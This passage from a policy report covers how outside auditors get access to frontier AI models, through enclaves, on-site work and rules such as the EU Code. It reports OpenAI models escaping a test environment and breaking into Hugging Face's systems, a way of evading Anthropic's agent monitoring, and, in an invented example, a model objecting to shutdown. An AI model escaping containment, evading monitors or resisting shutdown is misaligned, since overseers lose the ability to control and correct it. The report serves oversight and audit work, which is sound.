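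A developer could close this gap by also running its public service in enclaves that report the fingerprint of their weights. A match would prove that the audit and those servers used the same weights, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because harmless changes also alter a fingerprint. For example, the attacker's copy of the small network in the previous section behaves exactly like the original but would have a different fingerprint. Compressing a model from 16 to 8 bits per weight also changes the fingerprint. In that case, the developer could load the original weights into the enclave, compress them there and have the agreed program record both fingerprints.

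Two services with identical weights can behave differently because a developer may add instructions to each prompt or filter the replies. If the public servers offer no attestation, the auditor can compare the enclave's replies with the public product's, as with a remote interface.

### GPT-2 and a public biology dataset

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with public weights. UK AISI supplied the evaluation code and questions from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and UK AISI could query the model but not see its weights. The enclave certified that it had run only code that both sides had approved.

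Once the model and data were in place, the evaluation took under two hours. But according to Trask and colleagues, it used only five rows of the dataset, so this is weak evidence of how long a real audit would take. The trial tested whether a company and a government body could jointly control an evaluation, and they could. The model and questions were both public, so neither side had real secrets to protect.

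Beers and Toner expected that the largest models would require significant engineering work, and they left it to future systems to stop a developer from replacing the audited model with another. An enclave can enforce an agreement only if the developer enters into one, and in OpenMined's projects up to then, the model's owner could reject any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research.

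### Activations from GLM-5.1

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave audit that gives access to a model's internals. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, its interface lets auditors capture activations, steer the model, see which experts handle each token and obtain input gradients. Input gradients are enough for saliency maps and gradient-guided searches, but attribution patching inside the model needs activation gradients, which are not on this list.

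*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) sets out an architecture with the same main parts: an enclave, a standard interface for internal signals, and controls on what leaves the enclave. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface as a design that still needs to be built and tested.

Pour Demain has tested part of such a system on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 chips. It used vLLM-Lens, the plug-in for reading activations, on Tinfoil's platform. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that encryption made the model 33% to 38% slower. GLM-5.1's own figure was 33.4%, while the upper figure comes from a series of timings that they use to explain the cause:

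| Set-up | Encryption off | Encryption on | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens, also without recorded instructions | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU, the chip that runs the model, needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to generate one token. vLLM normally records these instructions once and replays the whole sequence with a single command. The plug-in cannot copy activations out during a replay, so it switches the recording off and the processor sends every instruction separately. Encryption hardly affects calculations inside the GPU, but it slows each exchange between the GPU and the processor. In these timings, encryption added about 0.05 seconds with recording on, but more than 0.5 seconds with recording off, even without the plug-in.

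The overhead figures do not include the larger slowdown from switching off the recording, which made the model 3.6 times slower even without encryption. The full audit set-up took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as the 0.445 seconds for ordinary vLLM on an unencrypted machine. At that rate, a test that normally takes an hour would take about five. That is acceptable for most audits, and developers could reduce the delay by switching off the recording only for the layers that the auditor wants to read.

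### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and secret tests

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first use of enclaves to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's secret benchmark. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

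Both tests used only prompts and replies, and the paper reports no activations or gradients. Its figure for computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from an earlier article by NVIDIA, the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing time.

The trial also fell short of the ideal arrangement. Gemini's software uses proprietary routines, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical file, because each build uses a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

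Google therefore owned the model, operated the cloud and vouched for the software. An enclave is supposed to protect the auditor's prompts unless the operator and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the operator and the developer were part of the same company. An auditor who wants stronger protection could ask for a cloud that neither side owns and check the chip manufacturer's signature directly.

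### Backward passes in an enclave

None of these trials reports a backward pass, and nobody appears to have published a test of one in an enclave on a model the size of GLM-5.1. Pour Demain's design includes input gradients, but the reported measurements cover only activations. An agreement to provide gradients from an enclave should therefore allow time for a technical trial.

Encryption should slow a backward pass less than it slows text generation. Generating 1,000 tokens one at a time takes about 1,000 rounds of instructions from the processor. Computing gradients for an existing transcript of the same length takes only two or three passes, depending on whether the system recomputes activations.

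Memory could be a bigger problem. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.1 needs about 1,490 GB, but eight H200 chips have 1,128 GB in total. An 8-bit copy needs about 744 GB, which leaves room for activations. An auditor who needs gradients from the 16-bit version would have to use more than one machine, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues list such clusters as future work.

The software would also have to change, because vLLM-Lens has no backward pass. A developer could put its training system in the enclave instead, but that might give the auditor a lot of proprietary code to review. A smaller program that only computes gradients would be easier to inspect. Before loading any secret weights, the two sides could test this program on a small open model by comparing the gradients it computes inside and outside the enclave.

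### Secure rooms

Developers can also protect their secrets by bringing auditors into a secure room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar arrangements in other fields. In American patent cases, for example, experts read the opposing side's source code on secured computers. They may not remove copies, and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices and have read-only access to the inspected bank's systems.

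A secure room suits methods in which auditors must see gradients. An auditor could inspect thousands of gradients on the developer's computer, change the analysis and try again within minutes, then leave with only the approved results. Nobody can memorise the 8,192 numbers in one activation gradient, let alone the millions needed to reconstruct a large matrix. The room offers less protection for facts that are easy to remember, such as the number of layers or an unusual training technique.

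It also avoids sending access credentials over the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that remote audits often require this, and that attackers could steal the credentials if an auditor's security is poor. They consider the risk especially serious for interfaces to a model's internals.

An auditor in a secure room still uses the developer's machines and has no cryptographic proof of what they are running. An enclave installed on the premises could provide that proof. The auditor could then submit secret tests to the enclave and check its attestation, while the developer keeps the weights in its own building.

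### Auditors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, auditors get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually while working in its offices. This lets them examine the company's practices as well as its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development.

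METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to evade some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw lay outside the model, so neither input gradients nor activations would have revealed it.

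In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Working on site let them ask how OpenAI had compiled its data and request a more complete set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved, as customers can with a public model, or directly access the infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

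Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want auditors to assess the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents and the alignment of the models. They also recommend that auditors have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, and that the developer give a reason whenever it refuses a request. If the developer's alignment researchers compute gradients on unreleased models, equal access would include gradients. The audit agreement should still name gradient access, because the auditor and developer may disagree about which employees count as equivalent.

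On-site auditors may overhear conversations or see systems outside their assignment, so they could leak information about more than the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, checks on outgoing material and a waiting period before auditors can work for a competitor. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Courts can also force disclosure of an auditor's findings, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

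### OpenAI's first phase

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent auditors "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length and reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

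| Organisation | What it examines | Extent | Announced access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Continuing collaboration | Model internals |
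| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including raw chains of thought |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Only Goodfire's terms mention model internals, and none mention gradients. Goodfire's researchers may use gradients to analyse internals, but the announcement does not specify their methods. Apollo Research's terms include the tools and computing power needed for independent testing. That could cover backward passes if Apollo is allowed to run its own code on the checkpoints, but checkpoint access can also mean only permission to send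 prompts.

Goodfire's work is also the least like an external audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. A contractor's access to internals is useful, but it does not show that an auditor would get the same access to check the company's claims.

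### Control over publication

Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

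Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part.

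In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before auditors publish them. A delay can protect the public if a finding would help attackers, but an agreement should set a deadline so that an unfixed problem cannot block publication indefinitely.

These rules matter especially for evidence from a model's internals, because a developer can plausibly call almost all of it confidential. If an attribution graph supports a finding, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the graph, and the public would then be unable to check the finding. Auditors could reduce this problem by agreeing with the developer in advance on a form of evidence they can publish, such as component scores under invented names, and by including prompts that reproduce the behaviour when they are safe to release.

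### The dispute over Apollo Research's access

Critics objected to the programme as soon as OpenAI announced it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that auditors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

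In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded assessment. Nightingale considers the access too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it is supposed to examine.

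OpenAI rejects the complaint. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during discussions. The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December.

The announced terms allowed this dispute because OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data without specifying how many models or which stages of training. Evidence from one part of one model's training could show that this part rewarded bad behaviour, but could not rule out that other parts did too. It would also do little to answer Apollo's other questions, such as whether models misbehave when OpenAI uses them internally.

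### Comparing the arrangements

The arrangements suit different tasks, and an audit can combine them. A remote interface is the simplest choice for standard methods that the auditor will run many times. An enclave is worth the extra preparation when the auditor's tests must stay secret or when the audit must include proof of how a program produced the results. Auditors who are inventing a method, or investigating how a company trains and monitors its models, benefit most from working on site.

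| | Remote interface | Secure enclave | On-site work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods supported | Whatever the developer builds into the interface, which can include gradients | In principle, any program both sides approve | Any method the developer permits, including inspection of raw gradients, plus interviews and internal documents |
| What the auditor must trust | The developer's choice of model, its calculations beyond the spot checks, and its handling of the auditor's prompts | The chip manufacturer, any code the auditor cannot inspect, and the developer's word on which weights the public uses | The developer's machines and records, which the auditor can partly check against what staff say and do |
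| What the developer must trust | The auditor's account security and the limits on returned data | The hardware, the approved code and the filter on results | The auditor's staff, who may see or hear unrelated secrets |
| Main cost | Engineers' time to build and maintain the interface | Legal agreements, code review and slower runs | Staff time on both sides; Apollo Research's planned pilot amounts to two person-years |
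| Maturity | NDIF serves gradients from open models, but the main commercial services do not offer them | Trials have covered queries to a closed model and activations from an open one with 744 billion weights, but no reported backward pass | METR has completed assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI; OpenAI's new pilots include internals only for Goodfire and do not mention gradients |

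## What rules and agreements provide, and how to write the access terms

Current rules offer little support to auditors who want gradients. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions them. American state laws and the White House accord focus on disclosure, compliance and the hiring of auditors, and largely leave the technical terms of access to the companies and their auditors.

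### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission (2025) published the Code in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code or in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. In a statement printed with the institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

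Appendix 3.4 requires a developer that signs the Code to give the teams that test a model adequate access, including activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought "as appropriate". The developer must also provide the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix also covers relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering support, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

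Appendix 3.5 covers outside auditors, whom the Code calls independent external evaluators. It requires adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", which lists the types of access, subject to background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights. In a comparison of developers' testing practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025) takes this to mean that outside auditors should also get activations, gradients and logits, but Apollo Research describes the list as access for in-house teams. The institute's reading fits the text better, because Appendix 3.5 refers directly to that list and calls for outside auditors to carry out the same kinds of tests. Even so, auditors are entitled to gradients only where appropriate, and the developer makes the first judgement about that.

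The Code also doesn't specify whether the auditor must see the gradients, or whether they are taken with respect to inputs, activations or weights. A developer could run the backward passes itself, return attribution scores and argue that this is adequate access. That argument would be good if the audit only needed to know which components matter, but much weaker if the auditor were developing a new method.

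The Code requires developers to consider the security risks of deeper access, which they could cite to refuse it, but the same sentence also requires them to put suitable security measures in place. Other parts of the Code list several such measures, including output rate limits and secure hardware with attestation.

A developer may skip the external audit if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It may also skip it if it cannot find a qualified auditor despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

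Measure 3.5 of the Code gives a number of outside auditors free access, after a model's release, to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The measure does not mention activations or gradients. The developer may not train on the auditors' tests without permission or retaliate against auditors who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

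The developer must also report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, on the access it gave its own teams and outside auditors. If the developer's researchers used gradients and the auditor could only send prompts, the AI Office can ask why. The auditor may never learn of the difference, because the report goes to the AI Office.

### The Commission's own power to test models

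Under Article 92 of the AI Act (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the AI Office can also test a model itself when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

This power became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reports that more detailed rules followed on 10 August, covering the technical means by which developers must grant access. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft listed internal access, weights and the model's hosting infrastructure, which together would cover gradients. Because that list comes from the draft, an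 expert drawing up a request should cite the adopted text.

Auditors hired by a developer can't use Article 92, which empowers only the Commission and the experts it appoints. However, a developer that builds a secure system for answering the Commission's requests could offer it to its auditors too at little extra cost.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act generally require developers to assess and disclose risks. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists the common duties under these laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, including transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. None of these duties lets an outside auditor examine a model's internals.

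Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements for access in connection with these audits, but not activations, gradients or weights.

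An auditor can check much of a company's compliance from records and interviews. The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework, and a company's promises there could strengthen the case for deeper access. If a company states in its framework that it uses attribution patching to look for hidden objectives, an auditor who cannot repeat any of that work has to trust the company's results.

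Other states are deciding who may audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws that California passed in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene groups that will write standards for auditing organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Standards written under these laws could specify what access an auditor needs.

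### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to set up safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

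The pledges are voluntary. They set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) and, as announced, don't mention access. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who can only send prompts.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave both points undefined. The table compares the accord with the other rules.

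| Instrument | Who receives access | Model internals mentioned | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | The developer's test teams and outside auditors | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Outside auditors after release | None, apart from the chain of thought | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Source code; the draft of the detailed rules also listed weights and internal access | Enforceable since 2 August |
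| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No auditor required | None among the main duties | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual compliance auditor | None in the summary of the law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | An external auditor whom each company hires | None in the December announcement | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December |

### What counts as appropriate access

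Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the Code's word "appropriate" more concrete. They match each level to one of the three standards they say the Code recognises.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | Matching standard | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, its training checkpoints and a version without safety training; read the chain of thought; switch safety filters on and off | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
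| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on unscreened data, change how it samples tokens, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also see and change activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune with a custom loss function; test the filters directly | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the audit |

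Charnock and colleagues provide gradients and activations only at AL3, even though they count reading activations as grey-box access and describe AL2 as the grey-box level. An auditor who needs only linear probes should therefore ask for AL2 plus permission to read activations. Their paper allows such combinations.

Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside auditor had piloted it on a closed model when they wrote in January 2026. This makes the standard depend on what developers have already permitted, so developers could keep gradients out of it by refusing to provide them. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art more broadly, as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and researchers already use gradients routinely on open models. Charnock and colleagues expect the levels to change, and caution that meeting the first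 or second standard may not be enough to comply with the Code.

Because the Code requires access to be adequate for the tests, an auditor can also name a test, show that it needs a backward pass and request that operation. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for external audits, similarly calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The AI Evaluator Forum, which they cite for the standard, recommends fine-tuning access for models that users can fine-tune. But AEF-1 doesn't specify when an auditor needs each method, so a developer can still dispute whether a particular test requires gradients.

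Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much confidence an audit should provide. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

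Brundage and colleagues say auditors should receive "deep, secure access" in proportion to the audit's scope and assurance level. This can include access to model internals, training processes, records of governance and computing power use, and interviews with staff. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it.

AL3 access does not guarantee a high assurance level. An auditor with access to every gradient of a model still needs evidence that the company uses that model. For some claims, such as whether staff followed the company's release procedure, records and interviews would provide more assurance than gradients.

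### The request from Apollo Research and AVERI

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI published a joint request for deeper access. At a minimum, they want auditors to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, intermediate activations and all relevant tools. If a company uses steering to reduce a model's awareness of being tested, they want auditors to get an equivalent way to steer it. They also want outside auditors to get the functional equivalent of every kind of access the company's own test teams used, unless the company can show that the auditors do not need it.

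Gradients are not on the minimum list. This makes sense for the request's main concern, test awareness, which auditors can investigate with forward passes alone. Fine-tuning is on the list and uses gradients, but the auditor does not need to see them.

Apollo Research and AVERI were writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, and they did not intend their minimum for every kind of audit. The omission of gradients therefore doesn't show that auditors can do without them, although a developer might cite it as evidence of that. For example, an auditor who wants to trace a model's behaviour to its training data needs the data and either weight gradients or a substitute for them.

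The parity rule could also justify a request for gradient access. Anthropic's researchers used gradients in parts of their work on Mythos Preview, so an outside auditor could ask for equivalent results, although attribution scores might be enough. The rule works only if auditors know what the company's own teams used, so an agreement should require the developer to provide a list. The rule also gives auditors little support when a company has not used gradients in its own safety tests, and they then have to justify the request on the basis of the audit question.

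### Objections about security and staff time

Developers' main objection is that deeper access could expose their models and trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI developers, says third-party assessments can complement companies' own tests "where appropriate", and stresses that they should be secure and fit for purpose. Charnock and colleagues warn of reverse engineering, but also that a malicious auditor could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and that leaked records of successful attacks on safety filters could help criminals.

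These risks justify controls on how auditors use gradient access, but they don't show that a developer must refuse to run backward passes, especially if it returns only scores. The model version without safeguards poses a more immediate risk of misuse, yet AL1, the lowest of the three levels, includes it. A developer that can manage that risk through vetting and isolated computers should explain why similar measures would not work for gradients.

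Staff time is a more practical difficulty, because someone has to build the interface, review the auditor's code and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with the right experience. They suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single member of staff to coordinate the audit. A reusable interface would also reduce the engineering work needed for each audit. Smaller developers have a stronger case for a delay, and the Code lets them ask the AI Office for help with external audits.

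A longer audit can also delay a release. Auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, far short of the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change during a longer audit, so the auditor might test a different version from the one released. One solution is to develop the tests on an earlier checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final model. Deeper access can also partly make up for a lack of time, since log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples.

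### Access terms for three audit questions

The example terms below are for an invented model with 500 billion weights and a width of 8,192, and the access statements describe invented audits.

| | Does the model recognise tests without saying so? | Which training data produced a behaviour? | Has the developer removed hazardous knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | An activation verbalizer and a probe, followed by steering | Influence functions, with a keyword search for comparison | Fine-tuning on some hazardous facts and testing on others |
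| Minimum operation | Read activations at chosen tokens and add a direction to them | Run backward passes for weight gradients and search the training data | Train a copy on the auditor's examples and query it |
| Gradients | None | Computed but not disclosed | Computed but not disclosed |
| Arrangement | Secure enclave | The auditor's code on the developer's premises | Isolated fine-tuning service |
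| Output limit | Descriptions, probe scores and replies | The top 100 passages and their scores for each query, to read on site | Test scores, plus a sample of answers to read on site |

All three agreements should identify the exact version of the model and require the developer to give written reasons for any refusal. They should also limit how long publication can be delayed, and the Code's 30 business days is a useful example. The auditor should write the statement of access and list any requests the developer refused. The developer may correct factual errors in the statement but should not be able to remove it.

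### Unspoken test awareness

The auditor runs 2,000 test conversations in an enclave, so the developer can't read the prompts and train the model to recognise them. Each conversation has ten turns, and the verbalizer describes one activation per turn from a middle layer of the model. The auditor doesn't need the raw activations, which would total about 330 MB, because the enclave can return the verbalizer's descriptions and one probe score for each turn.

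The developer built the verbalizer, so the auditor has to check it. One way is to run it on 200 extra conversations, half of which openly mention a test and half of which come from ordinary use. This measures how often the tool misses obvious awareness and how often it raises a false alarm, though unspoken awareness may be harder to detect. The auditor then steers the model away from test awareness and compares its behaviour with the effect of random directions of the same strength. The report could print this statement:

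> The auditor ran 2,000 test conversations on the model in a secure enclave. The enclave recorded a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer stated that the public product uses the same weights. The auditor chose the prompts, the tokens to examine and the steering strengths. The enclave returned replies, probe scores and descriptions of activations, but no raw activations. The developer built the tool that wrote the descriptions, and the auditor checked it on 200 other conversations. The audit did not use the model's gradients.

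### Training data behind a behaviour

Suppose the model sometimes objects to being shut down. The auditor collects 50 replies in which it does so and asks which training passages made them more likely. The backward pass starts from each reply's log-probability. The weight gradients would take up 1 TB per reply, or 50 TB in total. The auditor receives at most 5,000 passages with their scores, which take up about 10 MB if each passage has 500 tokens.

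Because the passages may be confidential, the auditor reads them on the developer's premises. The Code supports this request, since it names both gradients and relevant training data, each "as appropriate". The agreement should state which parts of the data the search will cover and whether they include the fine-tuning examples. Otherwise, the search could miss the source.

Even a complete search yields only leads, since influence functions often rank irrelevant passages highly. To test the leads, the auditor can ask the developer to fine-tune one copy of an earlier checkpoint on the top passages and another on the same number of random passages. If only the first copy starts objecting to shutdown, the passages can produce the behaviour. This still wouldn't prove that they did so in the original training. The statement of access should make these limits clear:

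> The auditor supplied 50 replies and the code for the influence calculation. The developer ran the code on its own machines and computed gradients for the weights in the MLP layers, but the auditor did not see the gradients. The search covered all the fine-tuning data and a random 10% of the pretraining data. The auditor read the 100 highest-ranked passages for each reply on site and compared them with the results of a keyword search of the same data. The developer also fine-tuned two copies of an earlier checkpoint at the auditor's request. The auditor could not independently verify that the developer had supplied all its fine-tuning data.

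### Removal of hazardous knowledge

To find out whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or only withholds it, the auditor prepares 800 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on 400 of them, and the auditor tests it on the other 400, which cover different facts. A second model, known to lack the knowledge, goes through the same training.

Random guessing would score about 25%. If the audited model improves from 27% to 55% and the comparison model from 26% to 30%, the audited model probably still had much of the knowledge. The comparison model's gain could easily be due to chance, which can make two scores on 400 questions differ by about six percentage points.

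The developer has to switch off its screening of training examples and its output filters for this test. It should run the altered copies on isolated machines and delete them afterwards. The auditor receives scores, and can read a sample of answers on site to check that the scoring works. The agreement should also set a generous training budget. If the auditor also wants a gradient-guided search for prompts that extract the knowledge, the developer can run the search and provide the prompts under strict confidentiality. The report could describe the access as follows:

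> The auditor supplied 400 training questions and tested the model on 400 others. The developer fine-tuned the model ten times, with settings the auditor chose and up to 2,000 steps per run, and did the same with a comparison model. It switched off its data screening and output filters for these tests. The developer's systems computed weight gradients during training, but the auditor did not see them or receive the fine-tuned weights. The auditor received scores for every run and read 50 answers on site. The audit did not include a gradient-guided search for prompts. Longer training or different examples might have recovered more knowledge.
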